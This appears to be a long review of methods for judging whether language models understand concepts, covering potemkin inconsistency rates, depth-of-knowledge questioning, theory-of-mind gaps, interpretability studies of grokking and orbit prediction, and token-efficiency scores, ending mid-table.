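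In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a new question about two people, where one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they would be third cousins, but rejected that answer when grading it. Mancoridis and colleagues count such cases because a grader who understood the concept would have accepted the answer. They call the result a lower bound because the procedure misses every case in which the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. The average was 0.62 on the doubled scale, which means about 31% of grades were unexpected.

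The term "lower bound" is too strong, because some of the inconsistencies counted may not come from misunderstanding the concept. If the model writes an ambiguous question, it can grade its own answer differently and still understand the concept. It may also alter an answer without introducing a real error, and the grader's approval then counts against it. In addition, under the instructions in Mancoridis and colleagues' preprint, the grader should accept an answer only if the reasoning is completely correct. A person who rereads her work and finds a mistake also contradicts herself, but we would usually take the correction as a sign of understanding.

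The two automated measures also conflict. Gemini-2.0 has a low incoherence score of 0.10 but the worst lower bound, 0.86, while GPT-4o is the most incoherent model but has a better-than-average lower bound of 0.46. Across the nine models, the two measures correlate at about −0.5. This could be chance with so few models, but two measures of the same construct should correlate positively. The lower bound correlates better with the classification rates in the main benchmark, at about 0.6 across seven models.

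### Objections to the potemkin argument

The objection to the doubling is the least serious. Models answer 28% of the examples wrongly for concepts they have just defined correctly, which is a lot, and the gap is also large for generation and editing, where the scores are not doubled.

The lack of a human baseline is much more damaging. Students can memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it. If that is common, a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people, and a model that defines a concept and then misuses it may be misunderstanding it as people do. Nobody has a full list of the ways people misunderstand haiku or Nash equilibria, so nobody can prove that a given set of questions is a keystone. To find out whether the models' pattern is unusual, researchers would have to give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly.

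Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks aren't too hard, and they show examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Some of GPT-4o's errors do look odd. It stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2 (any length between 5 and 9 would work). But hand-picked examples don't show how often people would fail the other tasks. The Reddit posts are a particular worry because the answer key is the majority opinion of three psychologists, so a psychologist who was outvoted would have got that question wrong.

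They also address the objection that one definition is too small a keystone. In a simulation, they required a correct definition plus up to four correct classifications, then checked whether the model answered all ten further questions correctly. The success rate rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added. They call this gain modest, but ten out of ten is a strict standard. A model with an independent 91% chance of getting each question right would still miss at least one about 60% of the time. A larger keystone therefore seems to help more than the rise in the success rate indicates, although it doesn't close the gap.

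Some failures may not come from misunderstanding the concept. A generation prompt in game theory could ask for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a set number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can gain without another losing). A model might know what Pareto optimality is but make mistakes in the arithmetic, as it might on altered arithmetic questions. Haiku, slant rhymes and two of the other literary concepts depend on how words sound, and language models learn mainly from written tokens. Someone who had learned English entirely from books might define a slant rhyme well and still pick bad ones. The classification tasks in game theory avoid most of these problems, and the models still got between 9% and 27% of them wrong.

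The formal result still holds, because it concerns only what would follow if models misunderstood concepts in ways that people don't. The experiment also shows that, for these seven models, a correct definition was poor evidence of correct use. That is enough reason not to trust a chatbot's grading just because it explains the marking scheme well. But the experiment doesn't establish that the models' misunderstandings differ from people's. Without that, we can't conclude that human exams are invalid for models in particular, since the same gap between defining a concept and using it might affect people's scores too.

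### Asking until the answers fail

Another way to test whether a good first answer reflects understanding is to ask follow-up questions, as an examiner does in an oral exam. *DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) automates this for factual knowledge. Software finds a fact in a source such as Wikipedia, turns it into a question and checks the model's answer against the source. If the answer is right, the software asks about a concept the model mentioned. For example, if the model mentions neuraminidase inhibitors while discussing flu treatment, the software asks about them.

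The questions become more specialised as they go on. Levels 1 to 3 cover common knowledge, 4 to 6 textbook knowledge and 7 to 9 professional knowledge, with specialist and cutting-edge research beyond that. The software asks 30 questions at each level. If A(d) is the share of correct answers at level d, the survival rate S(d) is the product of the shares so far, and the expected valid depth is the sum of the survival rates:

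S(d) = A(1) × A(2) × … × A(d)

expected valid depth = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(D)

D is the last level, and testing stops once survival falls below 20%. In Sheppert's example, a model gets 80% right at level 1 and 50% at levels 2 and 3. Survival is 0.80, then 0.40, then 0.20, and these add up to an expected valid depth of 1.40. This is roughly how many questions in a row we would expect the model to get right before its first mistake.

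Sheppert tested five unnamed commercial models on medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing, and reported depths from 3.45 to 7.55. All the models got at least 92% of the common-knowledge questions right, but their accuracy on professional questions ranged from 17% to 77%. Model A, the best in medicine, came second in constitutional law and third in quantum computing. This supports scoring each subject separately, as an ability profile does.

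The depth score depends on how finely the tester divides the levels. Model A's score in medicine was 2.51 with one level per tier of difficulty, 7.55 with three and 12.18 with five. Dividing each score by the number of levels per tier gives about 2.5, so "two and a half tiers" would be a more meaningful result than 7.55.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. Model A's accuracies in the first three tiers were 100%, 76% and 77%, which under the formula limit its depth to about 6.5 over the 11 levels it reached. Model D supposedly reached level 11 in constitutional law, but its accuracies of 97%, 80% and 49% would have brought survival below 6% by level 9, and testing should have stopped long before then. Sheppert has released the code, so others could recompute the scores. Until someone does so and names the models, the range from 3.45 to 7.55 is weak evidence about any current system.

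The procedure measures detailed knowledge, which is closer to defining a concept than to using it. Its questions ask a model to state or name a fact, so a model with an excellent memory could go very deep without being able to apply anything. The follow-up questions also depend on what the model says, so a cautious model can avoid hard ones by mentioning only things it knows well. Sheppert considers this desirable because such a model would be more reliable. It may be more reliable, but it would also score higher than an equally knowledgeable model that said more.

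### Knowing what someone believes and using it

The gap between stating and using something also appears in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measures the gap as a model's accuracy on questions that ask what a mental state is, minus its accuracy on questions that require using that state.

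Their clearest results come from SimpleToM, a benchmark of 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character lacks some information. For example, a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The model has to say whether she probably knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers.

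Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got 99.4% of the questions about awareness right, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Its overall score of 51.5% doesn't show these differences. Guessing would have given 50% on each kind of question, so the model can't just have been unsure about behaviour. It was probably predicting what someone who knew about the milk would do, a type of error that Saxena and colleagues found when they read through the failures. On the doubled potemkin scale, its score for behaviour would be 1.42, well above the value of 1 that is supposed to represent guessing.

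They then tried a reminder, in which the model first answers the question about awareness and the software puts that answer in front of the question about behaviour. Llama's accuracy on behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%, although the reminder contained only what the model had itself inferred. The SimpleToM paper had reported a similar rise for GPT-4o, from 49.5% to 82.8%. Some of the contradiction therefore comes from failing to use available information, rather than from lacking it. Whether we should say that the model understands the shopper depends on whether we mean the bare model or the model with the reminder.

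The remedy's 63.2% accuracy isn't far above guessing, and other kinds of help had mixed effects. When Saxena and colleagues gave Llama a solved example from the same family of stories, its accuracy rose to 66.0% on behaviour but fell to 14.0% on whether the behaviour was reasonable. The example may also have been a clue to which kind of answer tends to be correct.

The gap also varies a lot between tests. On another benchmark, OpenToM, it ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, DynToM, one model did better at using mental states than at identifying them. All three models in the study were small by current standards, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The original SimpleToM work also found large gaps in the leading models of its time, but these results don't show whether the gap persists in the leading models of late 2026.

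Saxena and colleagues also point to psychological research on people with certain clinical conditions, who can identify what others believe but have trouble using those beliefs to predict others' behavior. At least in this domain, then, a person can give the same combination of right and wrong answers that counts as a sign of non-human misunderstanding in the potemkin argument.

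## Understanding as internal organisation

Ability profiles and potemkin rates are both based on a system's answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block challenged tests of this kind by imagining a machine that stores an enormous table pairing every possible input with a sensible reply, and answers by looking up the input. It could hold a conversation as well as a person, but few people would say it understands anything. Some philosophers conclude that answers alone can't establish understanding, since a system that understands and a system that looks everything up could give the same answers.

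Nobody could build a table covering every possible conversation, because there are far too many, but tables can cover smaller subjects. A table for adding any two hours on a 12-hour clock needs only 144 entries. Language models can also reproduce passages of their training text word for word, so some of their right answers may come from something close to a table.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that we can find out whether a model does more than look things up by examining its internals. They draw on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. They think understanding consists in seeing connections, so they look for structures in the network that connect many cases. Their model-based view sorts these structures into three tiers.

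### Concepts, facts and principles

Conceptual understanding, the lowest tier, means connecting the different forms in which one thing can appear. When a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers look for a feature, a direction in that space along which the point moves when the thing is present. Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers read the texts that activate a direction most strongly to see what it represents.

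Researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and reached its highest values only when the input described or showed the bridge. The researchers then forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When someone asked the altered model about its physical form, it wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes. Researchers still dispute how reliable sparse autoencoders are, because some of the features they find may be statistical artefacts.

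Beckmann and Queloz call the next tier state-of-the-world understanding, which means connecting features into facts and keeping those facts up to date. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A move in Othello can flip several of the opponent's discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds which square. The researchers never gave the network a board or the rules, but it reliably predicts legal moves, even in a quarter of the game tree that they left out of its training.

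To find out whether it keeps track of the board, researchers trained probes, which are small separate models that try to read a fact off the activations. A linear probe answers "yes" when

w · x + b > 0

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. Linear probes did badly at finding black and white discs. They did almost perfectly once researchers had them look for "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Researchers also changed the activations to flip or erase a disc on this internal board, and the network then named moves that were legal only on the altered board.

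Principled understanding, the top tier, means having a rule that unifies many facts. At this tier, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a reusable computation. They work out from the weights what the circuit computes, then delete either the circuit or everything else to see how the answers change.

### Addition on a number circle

The clearest case of a circuit comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a small network to add numbers on a circle that runs from 0 to 112 and then starts again, so that 55 + 71 is 13 instead of 126. They trained it on about 3,830 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

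At first the model memorised the training sums, and it soon got all of them right but hardly any of the others. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose steeply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. In these experiments, grokking depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, or on a similar constraint.

By then the network represented each number as an angle on a circle. If the circle turns k times over the whole range, and θ stands for 2πk/113, the number a sits at the angle θa. The network computes the sine and cosine of the two angles and combines them with identities from school trigonometry:

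cos(θ(a + b)) = cos(θa) cos(θb) − sin(θa) sin(θb)

sin(θ(a + b)) = sin(θa) cos(θb) + cos(θa) sin(θb)

This gives the angle for the sum. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the start. It then scores every candidate answer c by cos(θ(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One circle barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 1, the right answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, scores 1, while 12 and 14 both score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely adds up the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight the five equally, 13 scores 5, while 12 and 14 score about −2.

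The researchers tested this explanation by altering parts of the network and measuring the effect on its loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. When they replaced 433 of the 512 units in one layer with the formulas they thought those units computed, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss. When they kept those five and removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been making the network's answers slightly worse.

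### Measures that moved before the test score

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they defined two measures to see when it had appeared during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the researchers remove those five frequencies. It is low if the network can still answer from memory, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circles.

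| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, test performance barely changed, while both internal measures showed the general method taking over. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay in test improvement to the memorised answers, which act as noise that interferes with the general method until weight decay removes them.

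Direct checks of an internal indicator against a capability are rare. Usually researchers have a signal from inside the network and a benchmark score, and must argue about what each measures. Here the researchers knew what the network was computing, could test it on every possible question, and could remove the circuit to see whether the network lost the ability.

This check was made in hindsight, though. Calculating restricted loss requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network, and they acknowledge that they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. The review also describes a later theory that treats grokking as a competition between a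 memorising circuit and a general one. That theory predicted new effects before experiments confirmed them, including networks that lose a general solution they had already reached.

The middle phase is also a good test case for definitions of understanding. At epoch 9,000 the network had much of the right method in place but still failed on new sums. Someone with a model-based view could say that it had begun to understand addition on the circle, although on an ability-based view it hadn't.

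### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

The addition network got new sums right because it had found a general rule, but a network can do well on new cases without finding one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the next positions of planets in unfamiliar systems almost perfectly. But Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses, without Newton's law that the gravitational force between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had acquired anything like that law.

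Many different rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner has to favour some over others. The test relies on this tendency, called inductive bias. If the network represents a solar system by its masses, positions and velocities, it should generalise in those terms from a few examples of a new task.

The researchers also used a simpler setting, in which the test is easiest to follow. An agent moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, train the network further on 100 labelled sequences, and see how it labels the others. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. A network that generalises by position will give the two sequences the same label every time, and won't consistently give matching labels to sequences that end at different positions.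 The probe scores each of these properties separately, with 1 being perfect and 0 uninformative.

For the orbits, the labels were numbers calculated from the masses, positions and velocities. The network did poorly, often making similar predictions for very different situations and different predictions for nearly identical ones. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the size of the gravitational force, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law all five times.

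The strange formulas show that the network doesn't use Newton's law to extrapolate. They don't show that it contains five other laws, because a formula search will return something odd for any set of bad predictions.

The probe also needs checking. In a further experiment on Othello, a network trained on game records scored about the same as an untrained one at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71) and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). But the same training raised its accuracy from 75% to 96% when it had to learn which player had more discs. The network had evidently carried over something about the board that the probe did not detect. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also transfer better to new tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97, but they compared only a few types of network.

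Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure on how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only partly, which would make it hard to calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates, in a simpler world with one planet and a fixed sun, and varied how many past positions the networks could use.

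When the network could use 100 past positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the network could use only two, the probe recovered the force at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. The same kind of network can therefore end up closer to Kepler's ellipses or to Newton's force law, depending on how much of the past it can use. The network with the longer record predicted orbits more accurately, although the force was harder to recover from it, so better prediction does not necessarily lead a network to the underlying law.

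### Decodable information and used information

Liu and colleagues conclude that one network computes forces and the other fits ellipses. Their evidence comes only from probes, which show that information is present but not that the network uses it. A probe could also recover a fair amount about the force from the ellipse-fitting network. Vafa and colleagues make the general point that when several descriptions of the world can be recovered from the same activations, a standard probe can't show which one the network relies on.

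Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with climate models. Such a model may have no variable for jet streams, though an expert could detect them in its numbers, and nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. The best answer to this objection is to change the network's internal representations, as researchers did with the Othello board and the Golden Gate Bridge. If changing the internal board changes the network's moves in the way the rules require, the network is using the board.

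The intervention showed that Othello-GPT relies on its internal board to choose legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues gave their own Othello networks new tasks, the networks tended to group together different boards that allowed the same legal moves. These findings are compatible because a network can use a representation for the task it trained on without using it when it learns another task. An intervention on the original task therefore can't establish the kind of transfer that people usually expect from understanding.

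Knowing what a network represents may also not be enough to tell which method it uses. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work on the same addition problem, in which networks placed the numbers on circles but added them by one of two methods, known as "Clock" and "Pizza". Finding the circles alone wouldn't show which method a network used.

### General methods alongside shortcuts

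Large models seldom rely on one mechanism at a time. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some general and some crude, which run in parallel and jointly determine a language model's output. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the total is around 92, while others compute its last digit, 5, and its last two digits, 95. Together they produce the right answer. People also use rough shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better than models at overriding them and looking for a simpler principle.

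The mixture makes a circuit harder to interpret as an indicator. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to content can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid argument about apples being fruits. The circuit shows that the model has a general method, but not that the method determined the answer to any particular question. To infer that, we would need to measure how much the answers depend on the circuit over many questions, as restricted and excluded loss did for the addition network.

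Researchers have started to separate the mechanisms. One group removed weights that matter only for a few inputs. The model largely lost its ability to recite memorised text and answer factual questions from memory, but mostly kept its ability to reason logically. This suggests that memorised material and general methods are at least partly separate in the network, though the result is still far from a score for understanding.

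### How far the results carry over to large models

Some findings from small networks also hold in large ones. Language models that do ordinary addition also seem to represent numbers at several frequencies. Larger models trained on Othello represent the board internally much as Othello-GPT does. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, determines when to break a line partly by rotating a representation of how many characters it has written.

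Researchers have not explained large models as completely as Nanda and colleagues explained a one-layer network that did one task. That explanation accounted for nearly everything that mattered in the network, but they say it took a great deal of manual work. Anthropic's researchers can now extract circuits from Claude models with much less manual work, but they do it for specific prompts, and a circuit for one prompt doesn't show how the model handles the rest of a subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still names grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated internal progress measures most completely. The large-model findings are good evidence that language models are not only lookup tables, but no one has checked an internal score for a large model as thoroughly as restricted loss. Simpler internal statistics, such as the deep-thinking ratio (the share of generated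 tokens whose prediction settles only in the late layers), are easier to compute at scale, but that ratio concerns effort rather than how the network organises what it has learned.

Most outsiders couldn't apply such a score to the leading commercial models, because the companies keep the weights private. Anthropic can look inside Claude, but everyone else has to rely on its reports or study models with public weights. Vafa and colleagues had this problem when testing three 2025 models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't train the models further, so they wrote a prompt that gave a simulated planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the size of the force at the rest.

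Most of the models' estimates were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text. They may have learned it but failed to recognise that it applied, or they may have been unable to use it even if they had. The researchers had only the models' answers, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

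## Efficiency as correct answers per token

Outsiders can count the tokens that commercial models write, even though they can't look inside most of them. The count matters because a model can often get more answers right by writing more. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 problems in maths, coding and science, and has since added models from 2026. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 26% of the problems right and wrote an average of 260 tokens. At the medium reasoning setting it got 86% right with 4,692 tokens, and at the highest setting 90% with 13,271. GPT-5.5's accuracy therefore varies with its reasoning setting, and it is hard to compare it fairly with another model without knowing how much each wrote.

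Anyone who pays for the tokens will also want to know whether the last four points are worth nearly three times as much text. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found that reasoning made up 94.7% of the cost of a typical run by a reasoning model. Du and colleagues go further and treat brevity at a given accuracy as part of a model's intelligence. That claim is doubtful, since we wouldn't call a mathematician less intelligent for checking her work, but the practical case for measuring efficiency doesn't depend on it.

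### Dividing the totals

Kaiser and colleagues measure token efficiency as the number of correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens, which they write E0:

E0 = 1000 × correct answers ÷ total tokens = 1000 × accuracy ÷ mean tokens per item

The total covers reasoning traces and final answers, and it includes the text of wrong and unfinished attempts.

Dividing total correct answers by total tokens is better than averaging the ratios for each question, which gives too much weight to short, lucky answers. Suppose model A gets one of ten questions right with a 50-token guess and gets the other nine wrong after writing 5,000 tokens on each. Its lucky answer scores 20 correct answers per 1,000 tokens and the other nine score zero, so its average is 2. Model B gets all ten right with 1,000 tokens each, but its average is only 1. Dividing the totals gives about 0.02 for model A and 1 for model B,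 which is how many correct answers a user would get per 1,000 tokens.

The CogniLoad logic puzzles show how much difference the token count can make. All four models in this table date from 2025.

| Model | Correct | Mean tokens | E0 | Finished | Correct when finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 6,897 | 0.134 | 98% | 95% |
| o3 | 89% | 5,869 | 0.153 | 98% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 6,232 | 0.123 | 98% | 78% |
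| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 14,416 | 0.052 | 77% | 97% |

GPT-5 is three points more accurate than o3, but o3 gets about 14% more right answers per token. o4-mini is one point more accurate than Gemini and gets more than twice as many right answers per token. Across all 25 models that Kaiser and colleagues ran on CogniLoad, the accuracy and efficiency rankings correlate at 0.63.

### Unfinished answers and wrong answers

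A low E0 doesn't tell us what went wrong. Kaiser and colleagues gave every model a limit of 32,768 tokens for the puzzle and the answer together, and a model that reached the limit before answering got no credit. Accuracy is therefore the share of runs that finish, multiplied by the share of finished runs that are correct:

E0 = 1000 × completion rate × correctness given completion ÷ mean tokens

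We can use this to break down o4-mini's lead over Gemini. The ratio of their completion rates is 0.98 ÷ 0.77, or 1.27. The ratio for correctness is 0.78 ÷ 0.97, or 0.80, because Gemini was right more often when it finished, although the puzzles it finished were probably the easier ones. The shorter answers from o4-mini contribute a factor of 14,416 ÷ 6,232, or 2.31. Multiplying the three ratios gives a lead of about 2.4. Kaiser and colleagues take logarithms so that the factors add instead of multiplying.

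The algebra is exact, but the factors are not independent, because an unfinished run lowers the completion rate and uses many tokens, which raises the mean. The published figures imply that Gemini's finished runs averaged about 11,900 tokens and o4-mini's about 6,000, so Gemini would have averaged more tokens even without the unfinished runs.

The completion rate also depends on the limit, which Kaiser and colleagues set low enough for the model with the smallest capacity. They accept that a model with a low completion rate under this limit may not have one under another. With a higher limit, Gemini would probably get more puzzles right, but its E0 could go up or down depending on how much more it wrote.

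A length limit can also go unnoticed. MiMo-7B-RL, a small model, got 6% of the puzzles right. Kaiser and colleagues attribute this to poor reasoning because they count all its runs as finished. But its right answers averaged 2,045 tokens and its wrong ones 2,048, a common maximum length, so a limit probably cut most of its answers short. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a very large GLM model also averaged 2,048 tokens on competition maths problems and got none right.

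### Allowing for the work in each puzzle

Mean length is hard to interpret when some puzzles need more work than others. For CogniLoad, Kaiser and colleagues define a puzzle's workload, W, as the number of checks and changes made by an imagined solver who tracks only the person in the question. The solver checks every condition in every statement and makes the changes when the person meets the conditions. For example, "people wearing green socks and a red hat put on white gloves" takes two checks, plus one change if the person meets both conditions.

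If T is the number of tokens a model writes, its overhead on a puzzle is T ÷ W, the tokens per unit of work. Mean length then splits into three parts:

mean tokens = mean workload × mean overhead × κ

The last term, κ (kappa), corrects for any tendency of the overhead to rise or fall with the workload. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on a puzzle with 10 units of work and 5,000 on one with 100. Its overheads are 100 and 50 tokens per unit, which average 75, and the mean workload is 55 units. Multiplying the two averages gives 4,125 tokens, but the model's mean length is 3,000, so κ is 3,000 ÷ 4,125, or about 0.73. A value below 1 means the model tends to write fewer tokens per unit of work on the bigger puzzles.

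All 25 models have a κ between 0.24 and 0.60. For most models, this doesn't seem to be because they give up early on hard puzzles, since their wrong answers are longer than their right ones even when unfinished runs are excluded. GPT-5, for example, wrote 86% more when it was wrong.

The mean workload cancels out when two models attempt the same puzzles, which leaves four factors, shown here relative to o3. A factor below 1 means the model does worse than o3 on that factor. The last column is the product of the four factors, apart from rounding.

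| Model | Finishing | Correct when finished | Overhead | κ | E0 relative to o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 1.02 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.43 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.79 | 1.06 | 0.37 | 1.09 | 0.34 |

The first model finishes its puzzles and uses about as many tokens per unit of work as o3, but it gets only 58% right. Its main problem is faulty logic, which making it write less wouldn't fix. DeepSeek-R1-0528 also makes mistakes, but it loses more efficiency through verbosity, using 45 tokens per unit of work compared with o3's 20. Training it to write less might help if its accuracy held up.

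Verbosity seems to reduce Gemini's efficiency more than unfinished runs do. In Kaiser and colleagues' figures, unfinished runs reduce its efficiency to 79% of o3's, while overhead reduces it to 37%, though some of that overhead comes from the unfinished runs themselves. Kaiser and colleagues use Gemini as their example of a model constrained by the length limit and name unfinished runs as its main loss of efficiency, which these figures don't support.

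High overhead doesn't prove that the extra text was useless. Kaiser and colleagues estimated how much a model could save by stopping as soon as the right answer appeared in its text. This would raise the typical model's E0 by about 30% on CogniLoad, but by less than 1% on three other benchmarks. Most of the text on those three therefore came before the answer and may have been needed to reach it.

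### Whether the rankings carry over

If efficiency is a property of a model, the ranking of models should be similar across tasks. Kaiser and colleagues compared 14 models with public weights on CogniLoad, GSM8K, ProofWriter (deductions from stated rules) and ZebraLogic (puzzles in which clues determine who lives where). The table gives the rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks, with a 95% interval in brackets.

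| Pair | Efficiency (E0) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CogniLoad, GSM8K | 0.88 (0.72 to 0.98) | 0.59 (0.04 to 0.93) |
| CogniLoad, ProofWriter | 0.71 (0.41 to 0.91) | 0.33 (−0.27 to 0.70) |
| CogniLoad, ZebraLogic | 0.50 (−0.10 to 0.94) | 0.35 (−0.25 to 0.88) |
| GSM8K, ProofWriter | 0.78 (0.46 to 0.96) | 0.30 (−0.36 to 0.71) |
| GSM8K, ZebraLogic | 0.42 (−0.09 to 0.83) | 0.78 (0.57 to 0.92) |
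| ProofWriter, ZebraLogic | 0.58 (0.14 to 0.88) | 0.29 (−0.30 to 0.76) |

The median correlation is 0.644 for efficiency and 0.343 for accuracy, and the efficiency correlation is higher in five of the six benchmark pairs. The exception is GSM8K with ZebraLogic, where the accuracy correlation is much higher. With only 14 models, the intervals are very wide, and those for efficiency and accuracy overlap in every row. Kaiser and colleagues' appendix contains a second set of efficiency correlations that differ slightly from these, with a median of about 0.61, although E0 should be the same in both.

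The comparison also depends heavily on ProofWriter, which is involved in the three lowest accuracy correlations. Without it, the median correlation for the remaining three pairs is 0.50 for efficiency and 0.59 for accuracy. Three pairs are too few to conclude that accuracy carries over better, but the result is enough to doubt the general claim that efficiency does.

The result for overhead is firmer. Steps in an arithmetic solution and clues in a logic puzzle are different units, so Kaiser and colleagues needed a workload scale that would work for every benchmark. They ranked the models by E0 and measured each item's workload as the number of tokens written by the highest-ranked model that got it right. The models' overhead rankings on this scale nearly match those on the benchmarks' own workload scales, with correlations of 0.94 or more. The scale's weakness is that a single model sets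 the workload for at least nine in ten items on three of the benchmarks. When the researchers removed the top three models from the CogniLoad pool, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77.

On this scale, the median correlation in overhead between benchmarks is 0.732, and all six intervals are above zero. Some models apparently write long answers whatever the task. That may be why efficiency rankings carry over from one benchmark to another at all, but it also makes them harder to interpret, since writing long answers in general isn't necessarily a fault in reasoning.

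The E0 values themselves depend on the test items. When the number of statements in a CogniLoad puzzle goes from 20 to 250, most models lose 70% to 90% of their efficiency, so an E0 of 0.15 means little unless we know which items produced it.

### Subtracting a penalty or counting only the gain

Du and colleagues chose the OckBench problems to make differences in token use easy to see. They kept problems that their reference models solved in 10% to 90% of attempts, then selected those where the number of tokens varied most. This probably exaggerates the differences. In their most striking result, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 at nearly the same accuracy (82.5% and 82.0%), and we shouldn't expect a gap that large on ordinary questions. A smaller gap appears in *GardenBench* (2026), a set of short daily tests, where Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2 had similar accuracy,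 but Claude wrote under 1,000 tokens and Kimi over 3,000.

Instead of dividing by tokens, Du and colleagues subtract a penalty from the accuracy in percentage points:

OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(1 + mean tokens ÷ 10,000)

For long answers, doubling the length lowers the score by nearly seven points. Du and colleagues chose the 10 in front of the logarithm by judgement, partly so that newer and larger models would rank above older and smaller ones. The score therefore can't be evidence that better models reason more concisely. They don't claim that 10 is the right trade-off between accuracy and tokens, and they show that the ranking changes little for values between 5 and 15.

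Wani and colleagues, who work at the computer maker Lenovo, ask a different question. A model that gets 80% right without reasoning deserves no credit for that 80% when we want to know whether reasoning is worth paying for. Their Token Economy Score counts only the improvement:

TES = gain in percentage points ÷ (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without)

A gain of five points for five times the tokens scores 1, which they treat as breaking even. They describe this threshold as a convention that users can change.

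Applying all three measures to the OckBench results for GPT-5.5 shows how far they differ. We calculated E0 and TES from the published averages.

| Reasoning setting | Correct | Mean tokens | E0 | OckScore | TES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26% | 260 | 1.00 | 25.7 | n/a |
| Low | 75% | 1,603 | 0.47 | 73.5 | 7.9 |
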